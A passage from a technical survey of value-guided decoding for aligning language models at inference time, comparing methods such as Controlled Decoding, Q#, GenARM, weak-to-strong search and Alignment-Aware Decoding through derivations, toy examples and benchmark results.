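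The KL weight η determines how much the spread of the rewards affects the soft value. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the soft value approaches the mean reward when η is large and the highest possible reward when η is small. When η is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the soft value exceeds the mean by roughly the variance divided by 2η. If the reward distributions after each candidate token differ only in their mean, every soft value exceeds its mean by the same amount, so the two methods choose the next token with the same probabilities.

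Zhou and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with a small decision tree. Going left always pays 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the frozen model picks an ending worth 1 with probability 0.05 and an ending worth 0 otherwise. The right branch has a mean reward of 0.05, so Controlled Decoding ranks it below the left. At η = 0.1, however, its soft value is

0.1 · ln( 0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95 ) ≈ 0.70.

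After steering, the second choice yields the ending with reward 1 about 99.9% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.999. This requires a divergence of about 2.99. At this η, the KL penalty is 0.30, so the expected reward minus the penalty is 0.70.

The table compares the two kinds of value when the frozen model goes left or right with equal probability. In both cases the decoder also steers the second choice.

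| η | Soft value of right branch | Chance of going left, mean values | Chance of going left, soft values | Expected reward, mean values | Expected reward, soft values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 51.2% | 50.4% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 62.2% | 0.2% | 0.44 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 99.3% | below 0.1% | 0.106 | 1.00 |

At η = 1, the penalty for drift is so large that the soft value is also slightly higher on the left. The order switches at an η of about 0.73. With mean values, stronger steering eventually lowers the expected reward, from 0.44 at η = 0.1 to 0.106 at η = 0.01, because the decoder almost never reaches the branch where it could do well.

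The comparison at η = 0.1 isn't quite fair, because the soft values also produce a larger divergence, 3.65 against 1.16. But raising η to about 0.26 lowers their divergence to 1.16, and they still earn 0.53 instead of 0.44. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that any policy falls short of the best penalized reward by exactly η times its KL divergence from the best policy. For Controlled Decoding in this tree at η = 0.1, that divergence is about 3.08, so the shortfall is 0.31.

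Zhou and colleagues also argue that Controlled Decoding can drift further from the frozen model than Q# does in this tree. As η approaches zero, they give the divergences as ln(1/p_L) for Controlled Decoding and ln(1/p_R) for Q#, where p_L and p_R are the frozen model's probabilities of going left and right. These figures cover only the first choice, but Q# needs a second choice to reach the ending worth 1, which adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to its divergence. Controlled Decoding therefore drifts further only if the frozen model goes left less than about 5% of the time.

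### Two objectives and two right answers

Mudgal and colleagues and Han and colleagues each prove that steering with the frozen model's expected reward is optimal, while Zhou and colleagues call that value incorrect. The disagreement between Mudgal and Zhou is only apparent. The theorem in Controlled Decoding is about choosing the next token to maximize the expected gain minus the divergence at that token, assuming the frozen model writes everything afterward. If the frozen model made the second choice in the tree, going right would give an average reward of 0.05, and going left would be better.

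Mudgal and colleagues say their formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind PPO and DPO. They add that their experiments measure divergence over whole answers, which favors methods trained on that objective. Their theorem is correct, but it assumes that later tokens are not steered, and the decoder steers those too.

The claim for VAS is stronger, and it is false. Proposition 3.1 of Han and colleagues states that π0(a|s)·exp(β·Q(s,a)), where Q is the frozen model's expected reward, solves the whole-answer problem of maximizing expected reward while keeping the policy's KL divergence below a limit. The tree is a counterexample. Its right branch has the lower mean, so no positive β can raise its probability, yet the best policy goes right whenever the limit on divergence is loose enough.

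The proof begins with the performance difference lemma, which is correct, but halfway through it wrongly optimizes one token at a time, as if a change at one prefix had no effect on the prefixes that follow. In the tree with equal branches, going right has an advantage of −0.025 but makes a later advantage of 0.95 available, which the proof leaves out. The proof also derives a steering strength that can vary from prefix to prefix, whereas the VAS decoder uses a single β throughout.

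Mean values are still useful, because steering with exact mean values never does worse than the frozen model. Zhang treats such a step as one round of iterative training, in which the improved model supplies the data for the next round. In the tree, a second round would correct the mistake. At η = 0.1, the steered model still takes the right branch 38% of the time and then nearly always reaches the good ending, so values measured on its answers would be 0.1 for the left branch and 0.999 for the right.

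### How Q# learns the distribution

Because the formula averages exponentials, Q# trains a network to predict the distribution of the final reward instead of its mean. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the network only needs to output p, the probability that the frozen model will finish correctly. For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the range of rewards into bins and training the network to predict the probability of each. The decoder computes soft values from the predicted distribution, so the same network works for any η.

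One can instead average exp(r/η) directly over rollouts. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for whole prompts, as part of a fine-tuning method, and argues that the errors are manageable under realistic conditions. The errors can be large when good endings are rare. In the right branch of the tree, ten rollouts would all score 0 about 60% of the time, giving an estimated soft value of 0 instead of 0.70.

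The training data come from a mixture of two models. In each round, Q# repeats these steps for many prompts:

1. The steered model, using the current network, writes up to a randomly chosen point.
2. The frozen model finishes the answer.
3. A checker or reward model scores the finished answer.
4. The score becomes the training label for every prefix from the switching point onward.

The researchers add the new examples to those from earlier rounds and retrain the network. The first round uses only the frozen model.

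In Q#, the steered model writes the openings so that the network trains on the kind of prefix it will have to evaluate. Otherwise, the network's errors could lead the decoder to an unfamiliar opening, where its next predictions may be even less accurate, so the mismatch between training text and steered text can get worse as an answer grows. The frozen model must still write the endings because the formula averages over its continuations. The correct value of each prefix therefore stays the same in later rounds, even though the network trains on different prefixes.

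With rewards of 0 or 1, the mean does determine the distribution, so Controlled Decoding and Q# can start from the same p and differ only in how they use it. Controlled Decoding multiplies a token's probability by exp(p/η), and Q# multiplies it by

1 + p · ( exp(1/η) − 1 ).

Suppose η = 0.1 and two tokens have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Controlled Decoding multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about 400, while Q# multiplies them by 4, as FUDGE does. For tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, Controlled Decoding multiplies the odds by only 1.09, and Q# by 9.6. With soft values, Q# therefore distinguishes more sharply than Controlled Decoding between a poor chance and almost no chance, but changes the frozen model's preferences less when several tokens are likely to succeed.

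This also limits drift from the frozen model. As η approaches zero, decoding with exact soft values approaches sampling only the frozen model's correct answers, in their original proportions. For a problem that the frozen model solves half the time, the KL divergence therefore cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Controlled Decoding has no such limit, because it keeps moving probability toward the token with the highest p even if the alternatives are nearly as good.

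### What the guarantee assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove that with enough rounds of training, the average penalized reward of the steered models approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, as they are in text, and that the network can represent the true reward distribution exactly. It also assumes that the prediction error accumulated during training stays small compared with the number of rounds. The algorithm in the proof tries a random token at the switching point, a step the practical version omits.

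Earlier guarantees for problems with so many states usually needed stronger conditions on the network or the environment. The new bound is still too loose to predict how much training a language model needs. It is proportional to the number of possible actions, which for text is the vocabulary size. It also contains a factor of up to exp((r_max − Q_η)/η), where r_max is the highest possible reward. For a token whose soft value is 1 below r_max, this factor can reach about 22,000 at η = 0.1.

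If rewards are 0 or 1 and the frozen model has a reasonable chance of success from every prefix it can reach, this factor is at most 1/p and no longer grows without limit as η shrinks. The second condition is hard to meet in practice, because the model has no chance of success once it has committed to a wrong final answer.

### A shortcut that fine-tuning did not remove

The first experiment uses a star graph, in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The model is given the list of edges, the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the route. Only the first step is difficult, because afterward the model can follow the edges. Models trained on next-token prediction learn the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following that path to its end, so with five paths they succeed one time in five.

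Zhou and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 200,000 such graphs and then tried to correct the shortcut with another 200,000. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and RPO, a variant of DPO, did no better than choosing a path at random. DPO often lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect path, and its accuracy fell to zero. Q# reached nearly perfect accuracy.

Controlled Decoding did about as well as Q#, so this result supports value guidance in general but not the soft value in particular. The tie makes sense because a frozen model that reliably follows a path almost always succeeds after the right first step and almost never after a wrong one. The right step therefore has both the higher mean value and the higher soft value.

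### Mathematics: accuracy and drift

The main experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The frozen models were the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The value network had 1 billion parameters and learned from 16 sampled solutions per training question in each of two rounds. Zhou and colleagues left out questions whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong. They set η to 0.1 and computed values for only the 20 most likely tokens, all in a single pass of the network.

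| Test and frozen model | Accuracy: frozen | Accuracy: Controlled Decoding | Accuracy: Q# | KL: Controlled Decoding | KL: Q# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q# was more accurate than Controlled Decoding in all four cases, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The MATH test had 500 questions, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. The reduction in drift is much clearer, with the divergence falling by half or more in every case. On GSM8K validation questions, Q# also had the better trade-off between accuracy and divergence across values of η. Controlled Decoding was more sensitive to η, and with very strong steering it did worse than the frozen model.

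The gains are much smaller than exact values would give. At η = 0.1, decoding with exact soft values would produce a correct answer more than 99% of the time, even on a problem that the frozen model solves only 1% of the time. Most of the remaining failures on such problems must therefore come from errors in the network's predictions or from shortcuts such as scoring only 20 tokens. Improving the network could matter more than choosing between mean and soft values.

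A 1-billion-parameter network also helped much larger models. It raised the MATH accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B improved less, from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller network and 46.7% with the larger. Its accuracy under majority voting, in which the most common of eight answers is chosen, fell slightly, from 55.6% to 55.5% with the smaller network and 55.3% with the larger.

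The same network can score finished solutions, which allows a comparison with best-of-N. Choosing the best of eight ordinary Llama 3 solutions gave 85.9% on GSM8K, well above the 78.4% for one steered solution. Choosing the best of eight steered solutions gave 86.0%. On MATH with Llama 3.1, best-of-8 reached 54.0% with or without steering. Steering therefore improved accuracy when only one solution was generated, but added almost nothing to best-of-8. It helped slightly more when the scores weighted a majority vote, raising accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 60.6% on MATH.

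Zhou and colleagues also tested their design choices on validation questions from the original training sets, so the validation scores are not comparable with the test results.

| Version of Q# | GSM8K, Llama 3 | MATH, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of training | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| One round | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| One round, squared-error loss | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| One round, values for the whole vocabulary in one call | 81.4% | 66.4% |
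| One round, only the prefix at the switching point | 80.5% | 64.5% |

Training on every later prefix helped most, even though labels from the same answer are not independent. Scoring each candidate text separately worked better than producing values for the whole vocabulary at once, consistent with the side experiment by Han and colleagues. The second round was the first to use steered openings. It added just over one point on each test, and the researchers saw no major improvement after that.

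### From correct answers to preferred ones

All these experiments reward correctness, which a program can check. Soft values face a harder test with human preference because they depend heavily on the highest-scoring endings, where a reward model's mistakes matter most. If the ending worth 1 in the tree were a bad answer that the reward model overrates, Q# would steer toward it 99.7% of the time at η = 0.1, and Controlled Decoding only 38% of the time.

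*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft values to preference data without a separate reward model. It compares each sampled ending with the ending the frozen model writes when it always takes its most likely token. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that the sampled ending wins equal its reward minus the other ending's reward. The soft value therefore has the same form as before, with log odds in place of r, plus a constant that does not affect which token is chosen.

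In practice, however, their network predicts only the average probability of winning. This replaces a distribution with its mean, a simplification that Q# avoids. Suppose that after some token, half the endings win 99% of their comparisons and half win 1%. The average is 50%, which gives log odds of 0, but the correct soft value at η = 1 is about 3.9.

Bobbili and colleagues report that PITA does about as well as Q# when Q# uses a known reward, and better when Q# uses a reward model learned from preferences. Their tests cover mathematical reasoning and text sentiment, so they offer little evidence about helpfulness or safety in open conversation.

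### Evolutionary Guided Decoding: retraining on steered answers

Liu and colleagues' Evolutionary Guided Decoding also trains its value network on steered text, and its tests do include preference judgments. The table compares its training after the first round with that of CD-FUDGE and Q#.

| Method | Who writes the opening | Who writes the ending | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | Frozen model | Frozen model | Frozen model's mean reward |
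| Q# | Steered model | Frozen model | Frozen model's reward distribution |
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding | Steered model | Steered model | Steered model's mean reward |

Liu and colleagues define the ideal value as the expected reward when the best KL-constrained policy finishes the answer. This leaves out the KL penalty for that policy's drift. In the tree at η = 0.1, the right branch would have a value of 0.999 instead of 0.70, which still leads to the correct choice. But leaving out the penalty can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, where token A offered a rare reward of 1 and token B a certain 0.3, the KL penalty at η = 0.5 made B slightly better. If only the reward counts, A is worth about 0.45 and ranks well above B.

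The strongest preference result comes from dialogue on HH-RLHF with Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 compared each method's replies to 300 prompts with the frozen model's and had to choose the better one in each pair.

| Method | Win rate against the frozen model | Estimated training computation per batch (10^15 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding | 77.5% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 72.5% | 4.00 |
| VAS | 68.5% | 0.25 |
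| IPO | 66.6% | 4.00 |
| CD-FUDGE | 64.9% | 0.25 |

The nine-point lead over VAS is substantial, but it required an estimated eight times as much training computation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the new method samples four answers per prompt and GPT-4 did not judge a version with only one round. Retraining does seem to have mattered in dialogue, judging by average reward. With blockwise search, one round of the new method beat VAS by only about 0.1 points, and the second round added most of the lead.

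In summarization tests with varying steering strength, the new method reached a reward of about 3.5 at a token-level divergence of 0.8. The other decoding methods stayed below 3.2 and got worse once the divergence passed 0.4, as expected if their value networks become unreliable on text far from their training data. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that corrects for answer length, the new method reached a win rate of 26.0% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, higher than both CD-FUDGE and VAS.

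The value network trained on a model's own answers is not always the best one for steering that model. In a safety experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one value network on answers from the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on answers from a version with its safety training removed. They then used each network to steer both models on 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The ordinary model's safety rate rose from 92.9% to 96.1% with the network trained on its own answers, and to 97.5% with the network trained on the uncensored model's answers. The uncensored model's rate rose from 65.3% to 81.0% with the ordinary model's network and to 86.2% with its own.

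The network trained on uncensored answers did better on both models, including the one whose answers it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model writes more varied answers, which would give the network more examples of both safe and unsafe text.

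## Weak-to-strong search: reading values from a small tuned model

Q# and Evolutionary Guided Decoding both train a new value network on freshly sampled answers. A developer can skip this training if someone has already published a preference-tuned model and the version it started from. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token estimates the token's value, and both models can be much smaller than the one they steer.

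### Values in the log-ratio

Let π_ref be a language model before preference tuning and π* the same model afterward. If tuning reached the exact optimum of reward minus the KL penalty, the soft Bellman equations give

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/η ),

where Q and V are soft values with π_ref as the starting model. Dividing by π_ref(a|s), taking logarithms and multiplying by η gives

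η · ln[ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use this relation to argue that DPO learns values for single tokens even though it trains only on comparisons of whole answers. They include η·ln π_ref(a|s) in the reward, so their Q minus V equals η·ln π*(a|s), but the log-ratio has the same meaning.

For the two tokens in the first example of the steering rule, where η = 0.5, perfect tuning would change the probabilities as follows.

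| Next token | Untuned probability | Tuned probability | 0.5 · ln(tuned/untuned) | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.413 | −0.264 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.587 | 0.336 | 0.8 |

The scaled log-ratios differ by 0.6, exactly as the Q-values do. Each is 0.464 below its Q-value, and 0.464 is V(s).

Since Q(s,a) = V(s⊕a), a token's scaled log-ratio is the change in value from one prefix to the next. Let s_1, s_2 and so on be the prefixes after one token, two tokens and so on. Adding up the changes after prompt x gives

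[V(s_1) − V(x)] + [V(s_2) − V(s_1)] + … + [V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})] = V(s_t) − V(x).

All the values in the sum cancel except the first and last. If the answer in the example starts with the second token, and tuning multiplies the next token's probability by 1.49, that next token adds 0.5·ln 1.49 ≈ 0.2. The sum is then 0.536, and the new prefix has a value of 0.464 + 0.536 = 1.0. Because V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the sum ranks prefixes of those answers by value, even if their lengths differ. For a finished answer, the sum is the reward minus V(x).

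Rashid and colleagues showed that an ordinary reward model can fit whole-answer preferences perfectly and still give partial answers arbitrary scores. With the log-ratio, however, the scores of complete answers determine the scores of partial ones, because a partial answer's probability is the total probability of all its completions.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia 2.8B, which they tuned to summarize Reddit posts. In a correct summary about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The log-ratios changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. This is a single chosen example, but it shows that a model trained on whole answers can be used to locate a mistake.

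### Emulated fine-tuning and chunk-level search

The most direct use of the log-ratio is to put it into the steering rule for a large frozen model π0:

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · [ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]^c.

The exponent c sets the steering strength, and V(s) cancels because it is the same for every candidate token. This method, emulated fine-tuning, approximates the result of tuning the large model. It requires the large model's token probabilities, and all three models must share a vocabulary.

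Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, avoid both requirements by scoring chunks of text. Their algorithm keeps W partial answers at a time:

1. The large model samples K continuations of L tokens from each partial answer.
2. The small pair scores each of the W·K resulting texts by ln π*(text) − ln π_ref(text).
3. The decoder keeps the W texts with the highest scores and repeats until all of them are complete.
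4. It returns the answer with the highest score.

With W = 1, the search is the blockwise selection of Controlled Decoding with the log-ratio in place of the value network. The large model only has to supply text, which the small models re-encode in their own vocabulary.

In the first experiments, a tuned and an untuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters steered GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A "gold" reward model provided the preference labels and scored the results. With W = K = 4 and L = 5, the search scored higher on summaries than the other decoding methods and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. On positive movie reviews, emulated fine-tuning at the best of five strengths scored higher than the search for the models that shared GPT-2's vocabulary. The researchers suggest that sentiment depends on single words, such as "love" in place of "hate", while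 summaries require changes to longer stretches of text.

The best search settings also depended on the task. With 16 chunks per step, reviews improved most when the decoder kept one partial answer and sampled 16 continuations of it. Summaries improved most when it kept eight and sampled two continuations of each.

### Steering chat models with a 7B pair

A harder test used AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Two published pairs of models guided the search: Zephyr-7B-β with its untuned version, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B with Tulu-2-7B. The table gives win rates corrected for answer length.

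| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

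The small tuned models had low length-corrected win rates on their own, 13.2% for Zephyr and 9.5% for Tulu, but both pairs improved every large model. Tuning had raised Tulu's own win rate by less than half a point, yet the Tulu pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's by 4.7 points. A model can evidently learn which of two answers people prefer even if it can't write the better one.

The search beat best-of-N in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 20% is about 1.4 points, so the consistent wins are more convincing than any single margin. Zhou, Liu and colleagues call the lead over best-of-N significant for GPT-3.5, but with Zephyr it was half a point. API calls made short chunks expensive, so they used chunks of 100 tokens, which made the search more like best-of-N.

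Best-of-N in this table also scored answers with the small pair, so the comparison shows the benefit of selecting chunks instead of whole answers. It does not show whether a log-ratio scores answers better than an ordinary reward model. Emulated fine-tuning was possible only with the two Llama-2 models, where it changed the win rate by about one point at most and sometimes lowered it.

### GenARM: a reward model that scores every next token

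*GenARM* replaces the pair with one specially trained model. An autoregressive reward model has the architecture of a language model and outputs a distribution π_r over next tokens. Its reward for a whole answer is the sum of ln π_r over the answer's tokens. The training loss for a preference pair is

−ln σ( β_r · ln π_r(winner) − β_r · ln π_r(loser) ),

which is the DPO loss without π_ref. During decoding, the rule is

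π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · π_r(a|s)^(1/β).

GenARM's reward model scores the entire vocabulary in one pass, whereas VAS must process each candidate text separately. With 7-billion-parameter models, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS. Training its reward model took about 4% longer than training an ordinary one.

The paper proves that this form loses no generality. Subtracting the constant ln Σ exp(r), where the sum is over all answers to the prompt, turns any reward r into the logarithm of a probability distribution without changing any preferences. However, the theorem applies to whole answers, while the decoder normalizes its probabilities at every token.

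GenARM leaves out π_ref, so with unlimited data π_r gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/β_r). Its score for a prefix therefore counts all possible completions, regardless of how often the frozen model would write them. Suppose that β_r = β = 1 and the frozen model starts with A or B equally often. After A, it writes an ending with reward 1 only 1% of the time and an ending with reward 0 the other 99%. After B, two equally likely endings both have reward 0.5. GenARM chooses A 53% of the time, because (1 + e)/(1 + e + 2·exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.53. The best policy at η = 1 chooses A only 38% of the time.

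In practice, training starts from an ordinary language model and stops early, so π_r keeps much of that model's fluency. In the main test, π_r started as a copy of the frozen model, so before any preference training the rule at β = 1 would square the frozen model's probabilities and renormalize them. Part of GenARM's gain could therefore come from sampling likely tokens more often. Dividing by π_ref, as emulated fine-tuning does, would remove this effect.

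On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM to DPO 48.0% of the time and preferred DPO 45.1%. GenARM won 54.7% of comparisons with the segment-based method of Li and colleagues and lost 40.1%.

In another test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model steered Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In comparisons against Tulu-2-7B, steering the largest model achieved more than 70% of the improvement from tuning that model with DPO. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual strength of w = 1.5, so the researchers had to lower w to 0.4.

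GenARM beat best-of-16, which used an ordinary reward model, in head-to-head comparisons at every model size. When each method was compared with GPT-4 instead, GenARM had the higher uncorrected win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected rate, which even exceeded that of the DPO-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers think the length correction favored best-of-16 because its answers were much shorter than GPT-4's. GenARM clearly needs less compute, since the large model writes one answer instead of 16.

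Users can also combine several autoregressive reward models by giving each its own exponent. With one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, GenARM achieved better trade-offs than averaging the weights of two DPO models. Its trade-offs were similar to those of reinforcement learning with a separate training run for each balance between the two goals. *PARM* (2025) builds on the same kind of reward model but, according to *UniARM* (2026), mixes groups of parameters inside one model instead of combining the outputs of several.

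### TITA: the same rule for images

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (TITA) applies GenARM's method to models that answer questions about images. These models often describe objects that are not in the picture. TITA creates its own preference data by having the model answer a question about several altered versions of an image and then merge the answers into one. It labels the merged answer the winner and the model's answer for the original image the loser. GPT-4o preferred the merged answer 97% of the time on one dataset and 85% on another.

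A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.4 hours to train on this data and steered models with up to 27.5 billion parameters. The abstract describes the signal as a log-ratio between the reward model and the target model, but the decoding formula multiplies the target model's probability by a power of the reward model's probability, as GenARM does.

TITA cut the rate of captions with invented objects from 48.8% to 20.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. SeVa, which fine-tunes the model with DPO, reached 20.5%. TITA's lead was larger on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in an image, where it scored 91.7 against 86.7 for SeVa and 85.9 for the unsteered model. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TITA cut the rate of captions with invented objects from 37.1% to 10.5%, and the time per answer rose only from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. An exponent of 0.6 scored best on a general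 test, and stronger steering lowered the score.

### W2S-AlignTree: returning to earlier branches

Chunk-level beam search discards a partial answer for good once its score falls behind. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use Monte Carlo tree search instead, so the decoder can return to an earlier branch. Each node in the tree is a partial answer, and its initial score R is the small pair's log-ratio. To choose which branch to extend, the decoder moves down the tree, each time picking the child with the highest

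R + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N) · (1 + w·H).

P is the large model's average probability per token for the chunk, and N and N_parent count visits to the node and its parent. H is the entropy of the large model's predictions, which is high when the model is uncertain. The second term favors plausible branches that the search has rarely visited, especially where H is high. After each expansion, the search sets each ancestor's score to the highest score below it. At the end, the small pair ranks complete answers from the most promising branches.

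For summaries by Llama-3-8B, the full method reached a gold reward of 2.18. Giving each node the average of its children's scores instead of the maximum lowered the reward to 1.46, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it only to 2.12.

For instruction following, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the untuned Llama-3.2-1B steered eight larger models, and two reward models scored the answers. The tree search scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Chunk-level beam search scored highest in the other four, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct under both reward models. The tree search's added complexity therefore did not help on these two models, the newest instruction-tuned ones in the test.

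### Alignment-Aware Decoding: going beyond the tuned model

Even a perfectly tuned model can favor the worse of two tokens if the untuned model strongly preferred it. In the two-token example with η = 5, the second token has a probability of only 33% after tuning, even though its Q-value is much higher. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* always picks the token with the highest log-ratio, which is the second token in this example. This method steers the tuned model itself, so it doesn't need a third model.

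Log-ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. If tuning raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 and another's from 0.3 to 0.6, the first has a log-ratio of 2.3 and the second only 0.69. The decoder therefore chooses only among tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the tuned model. Here the cutoff is 0.06, which excludes the rare token.

The researchers trained DPO models on a tenth of each preference dataset and scored the answers with stronger reward models. On the Skywork dataset, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 8.45 with greedy decoding, 9.04 with best-of-2, 10.03 with a version of emulated fine-tuning and 13.71 with the new method. Best-of-N needed about four samples and twice the compute to match the new method on this dataset. On two other datasets, it did not match the new method even with 50 samples, although it selected answers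 with the same reward model used for the final scoring.

A human study also found a gain, but suggests that it is smaller than the reward model's scores indicate. Forty raters made 502 comparisons of answers from the Skywork model. They preferred the new method to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, whereas the reward model scored it higher 72% of the time. If the comparisons were split evenly among the four baselines, 58.7% is about two standard errors above 50%. The preference over emulated fine-tuning was clearer, with raters choosing the new method 70.8% of the time.

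### Imperfect tuning and mismatched models

Real tuning stops short of the optimum, but the log-ratios can still be summed over tokens. Any tuned model π is exactly optimal for the reward η·ln[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)], so its log-ratios are always correct values for that implied reward. It is unclear how closely the implied reward matches what people want. If tuning had learned every preference at half strength, a larger exponent would correct it. But tuning may learn some preferences faster than others. Suppose the correct advantages are 0.4 for an accurate token and 0.2 for a polite one, and tuning has so far learned 0.1 and 0.2. The log-ratio then wrongly ranks the polite token first, and a larger exponent favors that token even more.

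Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch when they searched for the most probable summaries under a DPO model. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over keeping one, but with more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The tuning method also matters. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* gave mixed results on models tuned with PPO, although PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory. The paper attributes this to PPO not preserving the gap in probability between the two models that the decoder uses.

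The untuned model in the ratio must also be the one that tuning started from. When the researchers replaced it with a general-purpose Llama model of 1 or 3 billion parameters, the Skywork score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 19.27 to 13.08 or 10.88. The ratio then reflects every difference between two unrelated models, including differences that have nothing to do with preferences.

Even a perfect small pair can steer a large model wrong, because its soft values assume that the small untuned model supplies the continuations. Suppose token A begins a proof that the small model completes correctly 1% of the time and the large model 60% of the time, while token B always leads to a reward of 0.3. At η = 0.5, A has a soft value of 0.03 for the small model and 0.79 for the large one. The small pair therefore steers the large model away from a proof it could probably finish. Ding and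 colleagues rule this out by assuming that the small models' answer probabilities are proportional to a fixed power of the large models', both before and after tuning. Under that assumption, the small and large models rank all possible answers in the same order, which is implausible for problems that only the large model can solve.

Differences in vocabulary are easier to handle. Chunk-level search loses little because it re-encodes finished text. TITA has to translate the reward model's most likely tokens into the target's vocabulary at every step. This translation can only be approximate when a single token in one model's vocabulary corresponds to several in the other's. Unfamiliar wording may be a deeper problem. In its analysis of training, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives each pair of tokens from two answers a coefficient that depends partly on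 whether the tokens are identical. Two answers with the same meaning but different words may therefore receive quite different scores.

Ding and colleagues' results may include a case of this failure. For the pretrained models Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, choosing the best of several complete answers by the small pair's score gave worse results than ordinary sampling, according to both judges. On Llama-3-8B, one judge's average fell from −0.68 to −1.28. Pretrained models often write text unlike the chat answers used to tune the small model, which may explain the drop. A coding error could also explain it. The paper's main text defines the final score as a quotient of the two log-probabilities, while its algorithm uses their difference. If the code used the quotient, picking the highest score would favor answers that tuning had made less likely, because log-probabilities are negative.

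## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo: correcting for errors in the value estimate

Token-by-token guided decoders never remove a token once they have chosen it. If the value estimate for a token is too high, the rest of the answer has to continue from that token, and small errors at many tokens can compound.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* illustrates this with an alphabet of three letters. The frozen model generates a, b or c with equal probability, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. A prefix without a c has the same chance of success whether it ends in a or b. Suppose the value network's estimates are 5% too high for prefixes ending in a and correct for all others. A decoder that multiplies each token's probability by its estimated chance of success is then 1.05 times as likely to choose a as b at every step. After 100 tokens, an answer of all a's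 is 1.05^100 ≈ 131 times as likely as one of all b's, although the two should be equally likely.

This is the worst case, because the errors all point in the same direction. Most answers mix the two letters, so their errors largely cancel. Across all answers of 100 tokens, only about 10% of the probability ends up on the wrong answers, but this share rises to about 78% at 10,000 tokens.

The errors compound because the network's estimates for neighboring prefixes are inconsistent with each other. Estimates that are the exact values for some reward, even an unintended one, don't have this problem. The log-ratio of a tuned and an untuned model provides such estimates when it is used to steer that same untuned model, but a separately trained value network usually does not.

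### Letting partial answers compete

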